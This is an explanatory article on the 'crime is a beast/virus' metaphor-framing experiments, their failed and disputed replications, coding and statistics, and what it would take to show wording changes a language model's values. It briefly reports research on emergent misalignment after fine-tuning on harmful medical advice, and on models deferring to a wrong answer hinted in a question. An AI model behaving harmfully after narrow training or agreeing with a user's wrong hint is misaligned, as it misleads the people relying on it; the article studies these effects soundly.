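# Metaphor framing and its replication record: what it takes to show that wording changes a language model's values

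## What is a metaphor-framing effect, and what does it mean to say wording changes a model's values?

A metaphor frame describes an issue as something else and so suggests what to do about it. For example, readers may think of hunting and cages when a newspaper calls crime a beast, but of causes and vaccination when it calls crime a virus. A metaphor-framing effect occurs when people who read the same facts under different metaphors reach different judgments. Psychologists have been trying to measure this effect on opinions about crime policy since 2011, with conflicting results. More recently, AI researchers have begun to look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots.

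The best-known experiment changed a single word. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people recruited online a short report about an invented city called Addison. Half of them read "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and for the other half "virus" replaced "beast". The rest of the report was identical and described a city once in good shape that now had more than 55,000 criminal incidents a year. After the report left the screen, participants answered an open question about what Addison needed to do to reduce crime. Those who had read "beast" leaned more towards police and prisons than those who had read "virus", who leaned more towards social reform.

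The two psychologists had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast, to decide which answers would fit which metaphor. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and educate residents, and those who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. This step, called norming, uses a separate sample to find out how people understand the materials or the answer options before anyone codes the results.

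### Metaphor in words and in thought

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in the vocabulary of another, the source. In the Addison report, crime is the target and a beast is the source. A reader who takes the metaphor seriously can also apply relations from the source to the target, seeing criminals as predators, police officers as hunters and a jail as a cage.

The idea that readers do carry such relations across is a claim about the mind. Its classic statement is *Metaphors We Live By* (1980, reissued 2003), in which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people think in metaphors as well as talk in them. This position is called conceptual metaphor theory. Their first example is ARGUMENT IS WAR. English speakers attack positions, defend claims and shoot down objections, and on Lakoff and Johnson's account they also conduct arguments that way, with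 opponents, strategies, winners and losers. If a culture saw argument as a dance, outsiders might not recognise what its people did as arguing. Another example is TIME IS MONEY. People spend, waste and budget time, and they also pay each other by the hour.

Lakoff and Johnson relied mainly on linguistic examples, and critics have objected that how people talk is weak evidence of how they think. Flusberg and Matlock (2026), in *Metaphor*, list several rival accounts. On one, "my job is a jail" places the job in a category of confining, unpleasant places, without any mapping between two domains. On another, people understand metaphors by inferring what the speaker means, as they do with all language. The crime experiments were partly a reply to the critics, since they tested for an effect on decisions instead of gathering more linguistic examples. But a framing effect, if real, would not settle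 the dispute, because the rival accounts also allow for the word "beast" to make prisons look more sensible.

If metaphors are conceptual, as the theory holds, a text can carry one without any metaphorical words, and researchers designing experiments have to allow for this. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, therefore distinguish two kinds of frame. A metaphorical-words frame uses the vocabulary of the source, as when a reporter writes that candidates are "neck and neck". A metaphorical-concepts frame follows the logic of the source in any vocabulary, so an election report that dwells on who leads the polls treats the election as a game even if it never mentions a race. Which kind a study measures can change its findings. Brugman and colleagues describe an analysis of speeches by Barack Obama and George W. Bush that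 looked for the metaphor of government as a nurturing parent. The two presidents used it about equally when the analysis counted words, but Obama used it more when it counted concepts.

### Frames, restatements and new information

*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) quotes a widely used 1993 definition by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. Under this definition, a writer frames an issue by picking out certain parts of it and making them prominent, so as to favour a particular view of the problem, its causes or its remedy. Changing the facts is not framing in this sense, so if one version of the Addison report gave 500 murders and the other 300, the difference in answers would not be a framing effect.

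The clearest cases of framing effects use two logically equivalent descriptions. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and gambling on saving everyone, 72% of participants chose the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 people dying, 78% chose the gamble.

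"Beast" and "virus" are instead an example of what Flusberg and colleagues call emphasis framing, in which the versions are not equivalent and each highlights a different reading of the issue. Such a frame can influence people without supplying facts. In one experiment they review, students read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at their university under a headline about either free speech or safety. The free-speech readers were more tolerant of the rally, and the headlines affected tolerance through how much weight readers gave each value.

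Still, a frame is hard to separate from information. Readers assume that writers choose words for a reason, and someone who reads that crime is a beast may infer that the crime in Addison is violent, or that the report's writer knows something about the criminals. Flusberg and colleagues conclude that people respond sensibly when they answer differently, because the messages carry different information. They apply this even to the disease problem, where readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. One experimenter found that adding the word "exactly" removed the effect, though later studies conflict. If Flusberg and colleagues are right, a framing effect is not necessarily an error, in people or in machines.

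A literal control is a version of the same text without the metaphor, such as "crime is a problem in the city of Addison", and it serves as a baseline. The one-word experiment compared beast with virus and had no such control. Suppose that 60% of beast readers and 50% of virus readers ask for more police. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether beast raised support by ten points, virus lowered it by ten, or each shifted it by five. A fully literal control is hard to write. In the Addison report, even the sentences shared by both versions contain figures of speech, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened".

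### What changes in a language model

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given a user's text, called the prompt, the model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations at each step, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different recommendations on different runs. If an experimenter asks once with the beast metaphor and once with the virus metaphor, and gets police the first time and schools the second, the result is almost no evidence that the metaphor mattered, because sampling alone could have produced the difference.

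Taking many samples for each wording solves that problem, but a model's answers can also change when "reduce crime" becomes "bring crime down". This change in answers between wordings that mean the same thing is called paraphrase variation, and it is the baseline for a framing effect. If a metaphor changes answers no more than an ordinary paraphrase does, the result is not evidence that metaphor has a special effect.

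Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. This alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to every later prompt. Developers often fine-tune a model to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits the aims and values they intend.

A metaphor can go in a model's prompt or in its training data. Prompt framing varies the wording of what a model is asked and leaves its weights unchanged. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests whether different headlines on matched news items change how misleading or severe models judge them to be. Data framing varies the wording of what a model is trained on. For example, in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues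 (2026) masked metaphors in harmful medical advice, fine-tuned models on it and looked for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after training on narrow harmful data.

*FramingQA* (2026), a set of test questions for models, takes its definition of framing from Tversky and Kahneman's work on logically equivalent options. But its questions name either the correct answer or a wrong one, so they differ in information as well as framing. A model that follows the hint in a question naming a wrong answer may be deferring to the person who asked.

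### A changed answer, a lasting change and a changed value

Suppose a model recommends more police after the beast report than after the virus report, and the difference is reliable and larger than paraphrasing alone produces. This is an answer shift, meaning a change in what the model says on the test used. Calling it an answer shift doesn't imply anything about what the model will say tomorrow or about a different city.

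A lasting change in a model's disposition would persist after the metaphor was gone. An experimenter could test for it by opening a new conversation and asking about crime in plain words. Prompt framing alone cannot ordinarily produce such a change, because a new conversation starts from the same weights and carries nothing over from the old one unless the system keeps notes. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights. A model trained on thousands of reports that describe crime as a beast may still favour prisons when a user asks about crime without the metaphor.

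Even then the change could be a narrow habit, confined to questions that look like the training data. A value change would persist without the frame and appear across question formats, situations and behaviour. For example, the model would favour punishment in both free answers and multiple choice, for tax fraud as well as burglary, and when drafting a city's budget. "Value" here means a stable pattern in what a model prefers and does, whether or not it feels or believes anything.

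Researchers can easily mistake a change in a model's answers for a change in its values. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) points out that evaluations of moral judgment tend to put a question in one way and treat the verdict as a property of the model. The study keeps the moral conflict fixed and varies how the story is told and how the model must give its verdict. A change in answer may even be evidence against a change in values. If a model condemns a person in one telling and excuses the same person in another, the simplest reading may be that it had no settled view for the wording to change.

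Psychologists have met the same difficulty in people. In a 1974 study that Flusberg and colleagues discuss, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed participants a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" or "smashed" each other. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more than twice as likely to report broken glass, though the film showed none. The verb seemed to have altered their memory. Critics replied that it might have altered only their reports, because people who remember little rely on what the question suggested. The week's delay did not by itself settle which had changed. The findings have also not replicated consistently.

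### Reading the numbers

Most of the dispute over metaphor framing is about how large the effect is, and the studies report its size in several units. The simplest is the percentage-point difference. If 55% of people who read a description of crime as a beast ask for more police, compared with 45% of those who read a description of it as a virus, the difference is ten points.

When participants answer on a scale, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers spread). If beast readers rate a new prison at 54 out of 100 on average and virus readers rate it at 50, with a standard deviation of 20, then d is 4/20, or 0.2, which is small by convention. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen beast reader would rate the prison higher than a randomly chosen virus reader about 56% of the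 time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect.

Cohen's w does the same job for tables of counts. It compares the share of people in each cell of the table with the share expected if the frame made no difference:

w = √ Σ (observed share − expected share)² / expected share

With two equal groups and the 55–45 split above, the four cells hold 27.5%, 22.5%, 22.5% and 27.5% of all participants, compared with 25% each if there were no effect. This gives a w of 0.1, again conventionally small. The same ten-point difference would give a w of about 0.17 if the split were 95% against 85%, so percentage points and w are not interchangeable. According to the statistics blog Replication Index, "small" originally meant hard to detect. An effect that is hard to detect can still matter in an election or a budget.

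Statistical power is the probability that a study will find an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and Cohen's *A power primer* tabulates the sample sizes needed to reach it. With two groups, two possible answers and the usual 5% significance threshold, the total sample needed is about 7.85 divided by the square of the effect size w. For a w of 0.1, that is 785 people. A study with 200 people would miss such an effect about seven times in ten, so a null result would be weak evidence that no effect exists.

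A moderator is a condition that makes an effect larger, smaller or absent. Political party would be a moderator if the beast metaphor changed Democrats' opinions but not Republicans'.

A direct replication repeats a study with the same materials, measure and analysis, as far as possible. Here, researchers would give new readers the same Addison report and the same question, and code the answers by the same rules. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, prefer a wider definition, on which a study replicates an earlier one if any outcome would count as evidence about the original claim. Their definition makes it harder to explain failures by appealing to moderators (conditions the effect depends on), because a researcher who explains every failed repetition by a new missing condition has stopped treating failure as evidence.

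Research on language models has used the human findings as a premise. Hu and colleagues open their paper with them, and their first figure shows "beast" leading both people and models to favour jails and "virus" leading both to favour schools and jobs. Their introduction repeats the 2011 claim that a single word can powerfully influence how people try to solve social problems. It cites the crime papers of 2011 and 2013 but none of the later attempts to replicate them.

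## What did the original crime experiments find?

The claim that a single word can change what people want done about crime comes from five experiments that Thibodeau and Boroditsky published in 2011. In each, participants read a paragraph about crime in Addison and then either proposed a remedy or chose something to investigate. The words "beast" and "virus" led to different answers in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, but made no detectable difference in Experiments 3 and 5.

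### The five experiments

Experiment 1 included 485 students, 126 from Stanford and 359 from the University of California, Merced. It used more metaphorical language than the one-word version that later became famous. Crime was described as either "a wild beast preying on" the city of Addison and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, or "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions included the same statistics, such as a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. Enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, accounted for 74% of proposals in the beast group and 56% in the virus group, a majority in both.

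In Experiment 2, the versions differed by only a single word. The analysis covered 253 native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The result was much the same, at 71% against 54%.

In Experiment 3, Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether the word "beast" makes people think of hunting and cages even when it isn't describing crime, an effect psychologists call priming. They asked 236 new participants for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" (the most common answers were "animal" and "disease"). The participants then read a report that began "Crime is ravaging the city of Addison". This time, 64% of the beast group and 65% of the virus group proposed enforcement. The psychologists concluded that the word has to describe crime to have an effect.

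An open question may reveal only which remedy comes to mind first. In Experiment 4, 178 people read the one-word version and then chose one of four topics to investigate before advising the city: education, the economy, the police or the prisons. In the beast group, 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% in the virus group, so seeing the alternatives did not remove the effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that metaphors might build up long-term effects as people look for information that fits the metaphor and find more reasons to believe it, but they did not follow anyone over time to test this.

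Experiment 5 repeated Experiment 4, except that the sentence containing the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the start. The effect disappeared, with 31% of the beast group and 36% of the virus group choosing the police or the prisons.

| Experiment | Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | Task | Answers counted | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of report, with matching verbs | Propose a remedy | 455 | 74% | 56% |
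| 2 | Start of report, one word | Propose a remedy | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Synonym task before the report | Propose a remedy | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | Start of report, one word | Choose a topic to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | End of report, one word | Choose a topic to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

### Testing the contrasts

The conclusions about priming and word order both come from comparing an experiment that found an effect with one that didn't. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, described a common mistake in such comparisons. Researchers explain why one result was significant and the other wasn't without checking whether the two results differ significantly from each other.

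Thibodeau and Boroditsky did check, and anyone can repeat the check from the counts they published. In Experiment 4, the beast group chose enforcement topics 33 times and social topics 50 times, and the virus group chose them 21 and 74 times. The odds of choosing enforcement were therefore (33 × 74)/(50 × 21), or 2.3 times, as high in the beast group. In Experiment 5, the same ratio is (27 × 54)/(61 × 30), or 0.8. The difference between the two on a logarithmic scale is:

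ln(2442/1050) − ln(1458/1830) = 0.84 + 0.23 = 1.07

The standard error of this difference is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of all eight counts, or about 0.47. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z of about 2.3, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the position of the metaphor had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. This agrees with the test in the 2011 paper.

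For priming, the counts from Experiments 2 and 3 give a z of 1.97, which is just significant at the 5% level. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported a stronger result, but they appear to have used a second coding of the answers. They reported that 61% of Experiment 2 answers matched the metaphor, whereas the counts above give 57%.

Both contrasts also compare separate samples. Each experiment randomly assigned its participants to read "beast" or "virus", but participants may have differed between experiments in other ways. The null result in Experiment 3 is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the prime runs from 14 percentage points in the wrong direction to 12 in the expected direction, so the data are consistent with a priming effect of ten points.

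In Experiment 3 the words also came well before the question, so their influence may have faded. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that the words still had no effect in Experiment 5, where they came immediately before the question. This reply is reasonable, but the tasks differed, since participants chose a topic in Experiment 5 and proposed a remedy in Experiment 3.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky took the order effect as evidence that readers who see "beast" first interpret later phrases, such as "defense systems", in light of it. But the results would be the same if readers had decided what Addison needed before they reached the last sentence.

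### How the free answers became percentages

In Experiments 1 to 3, people answered in their own words. Two coders who did not know which version each person had read sorted the answers into enforcement or reform. An answer with three reforms and one enforcement measure counted as reform, and an evenly balanced answer gave each side half a point. The analysis of Experiment 1 left out 30 answers that made no suggestion, such as "I don't know". The coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

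The most common suggestion was to increase the police force. The coders counted this as enforcement, but police officers also deter crime and teach in schools, and people who ask for more of them may want them for those reasons. In Experiment 2, Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore also asked about the role of a police officer in Addison. For the 81 people who had proposed only more police, they used this second answer to choose between enforcement and reform. The gap then grew from 17 points to 22, with 59% enforcement in the beast group and 37% in the virus group. This step was planned and sensible, but it means that Experiment 2 has two results of different sizes.

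*When a bad metaphor may not be a victimless crime* (Thibodeau, McClelland and Boroditsky, 2009), an earlier report of Experiment 1, shows how much the coding can matter. It describes 463 students who had read the same text. As in 2011, 359 of them came from Merced, so the two samples are probably mostly the same people. In 2009 a single coder sorted the answers and split every mixed answer equally. Reform made up 31% of answers in the virus group and 20% in the beast group, a gap of 11 points. The 2011 coding gave 44% and 26%, a gap of about 17 points. The 22 extra students in the 2011 sample are unlikely to account for all of the difference. The effect is statistically significant under either coding.

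With a smaller sample, whether the effect is significant can depend on how mixed answers are treated. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated Experiment 1 with 115 people, about a quarter of whom gave evenly balanced answers. The effect wasn't significant when they followed the original procedure. Leaving out the balanced answers made it significant on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

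### The missing control and the missing pre-test

None of the five original experiments had a literal control that differed from the metaphor versions only in the key word. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added one that called crime "a problem" and found no framing effect, though Thibodeau and Boroditsky dispute that paper's coding.

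Experiment 3 is the nearest thing to a baseline in the 2011 study, because the report itself did not mention a beast or a virus. Thibodeau and Boroditsky treated it as one, writing that people seemed to favour neither enforcement nor reform without a metaphor, so both metaphors must have had an influence. But they also reported that 64% of answers in Experiment 3 favoured enforcement, significantly more than half. The answers split evenly only after they reclassified the "more police" answers. On the original coding, the beast group in Experiment 2 was seven points above this baseline and the virus group ten points below it, and neither gap is statistically significant. Both metaphors may have shifted opinion, or "virus" may have caused most of the shift.

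Steen and colleagues also questioned how far the effect depends on one word. The rest of the crime report says the city was "in good shape" and then "succumbed" to crime, and readers can read these phrases as continuing either metaphor. If the effect needs such phrases, "beast" might do nothing in a plainer text. The 2011 experiments did not test this. Thibodeau and Boroditsky did not dispute that the surrounding text matters, since their own explanation of the order effect depends on it.

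The experiments had no pre-test either, so nobody knows what the participants thought about crime policy before they read the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky defended this choice in a later paper, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference afterwards must come from the metaphor. They also argued that a pre-test could distort the results, because people like to stay consistent with an answer they have just given. They are right that a pre-test isn't needed to show that the two metaphors have different effects, but without one we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind or only formed an opinion about a city they had never heard of.

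They were sceptical about literal controls too. In 2015 they asked 248 people to rate how severe different phrases made crime seem, on a scale of about 100 points. "Beast" scored 80 and "virus" 78, but "problem" scored 58. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors at 81, but people found it a much more ordinary thing to say. A literal control sentence therefore also differs from the metaphors in other ways, which makes a comparison with "problem" hard to interpret, but a baseline is still needed.

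### Choosing from a list

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, avoided having to code free answers by giving people a fixed set of policies. They first checked that people saw the connection between the metaphors and the policies. They told 226 participants that one official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and asked them to guess which programme each official supported. Participants guessed that the official who called crime a beast supported an enforcement programme 87% of the time, compared with 40% for the official who called it a virus.

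Across the next three experiments, 939 people read the one-word version and ranked or selected policies for Addison. The options were street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform and economic welfare, and two experiments added neighbourhood watches. A separate group of 35 people had rated each policy from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Patrols and prison sentences scored above 85, and education and welfare scored about 20 or less. Neighbourhood watches scored 59, only just on the enforcement side, and the later dispute over coding was about this option.

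In the beast group, 42% ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% in the virus group. The gap was between 10 and 13 percentage points in each of the three experiments, and it remained when the analysis excluded everyone who chose neighbourhood watches. The combined effect (Cohen's w) is about 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the significant effects of 2011, and all of these are small by convention. These experiments are still the best evidence in the original work, because the sample is large, the coding is simple and the result appears in all three.

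The overall popularity of enforcement varied much more than the metaphor effect did. It was 19% in the first of these three experiments, 76% in the second and 39% in the third. Thibodeau and Boroditsky attributed this partly to the neighbourhood-watch option and partly to more conservative participants. But the second and third experiments both offered that option, and enforcement still differed by 37 points between them. Something other than the metaphor caused that gap, which was more than three times as large as the metaphor effect. One visible difference is that people dragged their choices into a box in the second experiment and reordered a list in the third.

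### Did readers notice the influence?

According to Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the metaphors influence people without their realising it. In 2011 they asked participants to mark the part of the report that had most influenced their answer. In Experiment 1, only 15 of the 485 students marked the metaphor, and most marked the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions. The share who marked the metaphor was 7% in Experiment 2 and 15% in Experiment 4. Excluding these people did not change the results.

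But the question asked only for the most influential part. A reader could know that "beast" had affected how they read the report and still think that the figure of 55,000 crimes mattered more. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also worried in 2013 that people might cite statistics to look rational. So in two of the 2013 experiments they tested memory instead by asking participants to fill in the blank in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". About 47% remembered the word or something close to it. Among those who remembered, 54% had chosen a policy that matched their metaphor, compared with 56% of those who had forgotten.

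This test is better but imprecise. If the metaphor had no effect, about 50% of choices would match it, so the effect in each group is only four to six points. With 246 people who remembered and 278 who forgot, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is more than eight points. The data fit an equal effect in both groups, but also a considerably larger effect among those who remembered.

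Participants who could not recall the metaphor may also have noticed it while reading and then forgotten it. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks set out criteria for tests of awareness. One is that the test should come during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, because people forget. The blank sentence came after participants had weighed up and sorted several policies. Another criterion is that the test should ask about the immediate cause of the decision. Someone may choose spinach because they believe it is healthy, but have forgotten that the belief came from their mother. Newell and Shanks would not call that an unconscious decision. Similarly, someone who read the beast version may choose patrols because they have come to think that Addison's criminals are violent. They know why they chose patrols, even if they cannot say where the impression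 of violence came from.

The experiments establish that few people name the metaphor as their main reason. This is a weaker finding than showing that the metaphor influences people who are unaware of it.

### Metaphor and party

Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote in the abstract of their 2011 paper that the metaphors produced larger differences in opinion than those between Democrats and Republicans. Stanford repeated the comparison in its press release, *Study shows how metaphors shape the debate about crime fighting* (2011), and gave the differences as about 20% for the metaphor and 10% for party.

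The analysis behind this claim is in the paper's closing discussion. Across Experiments 2 to 5, 48% of Republicans' answers favoured enforcement, compared with 40% for Democrats and Independents together. Thibodeau and Boroditsky compared this eight-point gap with the metaphor gaps of 18 to 22 points in Experiments 2 and 4. They averaged the party gap over all four experiments but took the metaphor gap only from the two in which the metaphor had worked. If we add Experiment 5, where the metaphor came last, the average metaphor gap falls to between 11 and 13 points, depending on how we count the "more police" answers.

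They also reported that the metaphor significantly predicted answers in Experiments 2 and 4, while party did not significantly improve the prediction. This is the mistake Gelman described. A significant result for metaphor and a non-significant result for party do not show that metaphor is the stronger predictor, especially since only 85 of the participants in those two experiments were Republicans.

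Those Republicans also showed no sign of being swayed. Only 49% of their answers matched the metaphor they had read, about what chance would produce, compared with 63% for Democrats and Independents. The press release still said the metaphor affected people "regardless of their political persuasion". The pattern appeared again in 2013 but was not significant in the new data alone (p = 0.09). It became significant when Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the new data with the 2011 results in which they had first noticed it.

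In the larger samples, the party gap was bigger than the metaphor gap, the reverse of what the abstract reported. In the three 2013 experiments with fixed options, 55% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats chose an enforcement policy, a difference about twice the metaphor gap of 11 points. By 2015, Thibodeau and Boroditsky put the party gap at 10 to 20 points and the metaphor gap at 5 to 7.

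## Why did later studies of the same experiment disagree?

By 2013, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had found an effect of the crime metaphor in six experiments. A year later, a group in Amsterdam ran four experiments with the same crime report and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that the Amsterdam data did contain the effect, but that an out-of-date classification of one answer option had hidden it. The option was a proposal for neighbourhood watches, and most of the disagreement is about whether it counts as enforcement or reform.

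### Four experiments without a framing effect

Steen and colleagues made three changes to the original design. They added a literal control, "Crime is a problem". They wrote a second version of the report without the phrases that could continue either metaphor, so that it described Addison as formerly "secure" instead of "in good shape". In the first two experiments, they asked people to rank the policies before reading the report as well as after.

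Experiment 1 was conducted in Dutch in the Netherlands. Its report was about the real city of Almere, because Dutch readers would have known that a city with such a rise in crime did not exist. The other three experiments used a report about Addison and recruited American participants from Mechanical Turk. Experiment 3 dropped the first ranking in case it had influenced the second, and Experiment 4 repeated Experiment 3 with about four times as many people.

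Participants ranked the same five policies as in 2013, and Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two choices were enforcement policies. In Experiment 4, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Neither the choice of word nor the supporting phrases had a significant effect in any of the four experiments. Counting only first choices gave the same result.

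| Experiment | Participants | First choice was enforcement: problem | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Netherlands) | 253 | 77% | 79% | 84% |
| 2 (United States) | 259 | 65% | 51% | 60% |
| 3 (United States, no first ranking) | 252 | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| 4 (United States, no first ranking) | 1,026 | 56% | 53% | 55% |

The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably. Steen and colleagues calculated that each had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but only a 27% or 28% chance of detecting a small one, and they wrote that they could not completely rule out a small effect. They needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting one, so they recruited 1,205 for Experiment 4 and kept 1,026 after exclusions. There, beast readers chose enforcement 2.4 percentage points less often than virus readers, with a 95% confidence interval from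 about ten points less often to five points more often. If the coding is right, this result is hard to reconcile with the 11-point gap of 2013.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that even Experiment 4 may have been too small, because its participants were split among six texts and only 350 of them read the original report with "beast" or "virus". The objection is partly reasonable, since an effect that depends on the supporting phrases would appear only in those 350. But Steen and colleagues had looked for such a pattern and found no sign that the phrases made the metaphors more effective.

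### The effect of reading about crime at all

The first two experiments did find one large effect, a shift towards enforcement after people read the report, but it was much the same whichever word they had read. In Experiment 1, the share of Dutch participants who put an enforcement policy first rose from 58% before reading to 80% afterwards. In Experiment 2, it rose from 34% to 58%. Steen and colleagues concluded that exposure to a text about crime makes people favour enforcement, and they linked this to research in which people who see more crime in the media become more afraid of it.

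That conclusion goes further than the design allows, because the two rankings covered different situations. The first concerned crime in the country's ten largest cities, and the second concerned a single city where crime was rising fast. People may want more police in a city with a sudden crime wave than in big cities generally, without having become any more punitive. A reviewer of the paper similarly argued that the report describes an outbreak, and that a text about long-term prevention might have pushed people towards reform. The study had no group that ranked policies for Addison without reading about a crime wave to help separate these explanations.

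Thibodeau and Boroditsky also suggested that people who answer the same question twice within minutes may suppose that the experimenter wants a different answer the second time. Their other objection to a pre-test was that people like to stay consistent, which could hide an effect of the metaphor. Experiments 2 and 3 provide some evidence against this second concern. They used the same text and website a month apart, and only Experiment 2 asked for a ranking before people read the text. After reading, 58% chose enforcement in both experiments, and neither found a framing effect.

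Steen and colleagues also wrote that all three words had led people to "a preference for enforcement-oriented policies". But they classed three of the five options as enforcement, so someone choosing at random would put an enforcement policy first 60% of the time. In the three American experiments, the share after reading was between 55% and 58%. Under their coding, people did move towards enforcement, but the Americans ended up with no clear preference for it. Part of the move may also have been towards neighbourhood watches, which count as enforcement only under some classifications.

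### One option changes sides

One of the five policy options was "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach". In the 2011 norms, it scored 59 on a scale from reform (0) to enforcement (100). For their 2015 reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had 242 people rate the policies again, and its score fell to 37, while the other four hardly changed. The same people also picked the policy that best fitted each metaphor, and they matched neighbourhood watches to the virus more often than to the beast. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the public had come to see neighbourhood watches as reform, perhaps because the recession had ended or because of news stories about race and policing in 2013 and 2014.

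They then combined the 350 relevant participants from the Amsterdam group's Experiment 4 with 526 new American participants, who read the same report and ranked the same five policies. Their published counts show that the result depends heavily on one option.

| How neighbourhood watches count | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As enforcement (2011 norms) | 54.4% | 61.1% | −6.8 points |
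| As reform (2014 norms) | 34.0% | 29.6% | +4.5 points |
| Left out | 42.7% | 43.2% | −0.5 points |

With the old coding, the metaphors appear to have the opposite of the predicted effect, and the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.04 from the raw counts). The gap is in the predicted direction with the new coding. It disappears if we leave out everyone who chose neighbourhood watches. This check is rough, since the metaphor may have influenced who chose that option. But when Thibodeau and Boroditsky used the same check in 2013, the effect remained.

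The word did seem to change which policies people picked. When the policies were not grouped into enforcement and reform, the distribution of choices differed between beast and virus readers (p = 0.003 in the combined data). Nearly all of the difference came from neighbourhood watches, which 32% of virus readers and 20% of beast readers chose. The largest of the other four differences was opposite to the prediction, with 24% of beast readers and 18% of virus readers choosing economic welfare. So the evidence that the metaphor influenced choices in 2014 is stronger than the evidence that it influenced how punitive people were.

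### Is the new coding legitimate?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky had good reasons to check the norms again. A coding scheme should reflect how participants understand the options, and ratings from 242 people in late 2014 are better evidence of that than ratings from 35 people in 2011. The matching task supported the same conclusion as the ratings. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also been wary of this option from the start, and left it out of one experiment in 2013 because it seemed to mix enforcement and reform.

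The main reason for caution is that the new norming study came after the answers it was used to reclassify. *Metaphors Affect Reasoning* (Thibodeau, Iyiewaure and Boroditsky, 2015), a conference paper on the same data, dates the norming study to December 2014, four months after the Amsterdam group had collected those answers. The longer reply adds that Thibodeau and Boroditsky discovered "an interesting new pattern" through access to the answers and then followed it up. They therefore knew, or could have known, which classification would restore the effect. The norms may still be right, but the 350 reclassified answers can't count as independent confirmation. The 526 new answers are better evidence because Thibodeau and Boroditsky collected them after noticing the pattern.

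It is also unclear whether public opinion changed. With only 35 raters, the score of 59 had a margin of error of about nine points, so the option may never have been clearly on the enforcement side. The 2014 raters had always just finished matching policies to metaphors, which could have influenced their ratings. The option also combines two proposals, so people may call it enforcement if they think of neighbours looking out for burglars, or reform if they think of community outreach. Its 2014 ratings had a standard deviation of 29 points, which means people disagreed widely about it. Assigning every choice of the option to either category will therefore misclassify many of them.

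Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that repeating an experiment exactly can mislead if the meaning of its materials has changed. The German psychologists Christmann and Göhring accepted that the reanalysis had "replicated the effect after all", but said the evidence as a whole allowed no clear-cut conclusion. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's conclusion is sound, but researchers can use it to excuse any failed replication if they look for changes in meaning only after a failure. In this case, nobody had proposed new norms while the old ones were giving the expected result.

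### Averages, odds and stepwise models

The researchers also disagreed about statistics. Steen and colleagues used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares groups' average scores. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that scores of 0, 1 or 2 are really categories, and that ANOVA can miss real effects in such data as well as find false ones. They preferred to use logistic regression, which models the odds of choosing one category over another, and to analyse only the first choice, which people probably consider most carefully.

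Thibodeau and Boroditsky were right that logistic regression suits such data better, but this does not explain the null result. Steen and colleagues had also reported a logistic regression on first choices, and it showed no significant effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments (p-values from 0.28 to 0.91). When Thibodeau and Boroditsky applied their own method to Steen and colleagues' data with the old coding, they also found no main effect of the metaphor.

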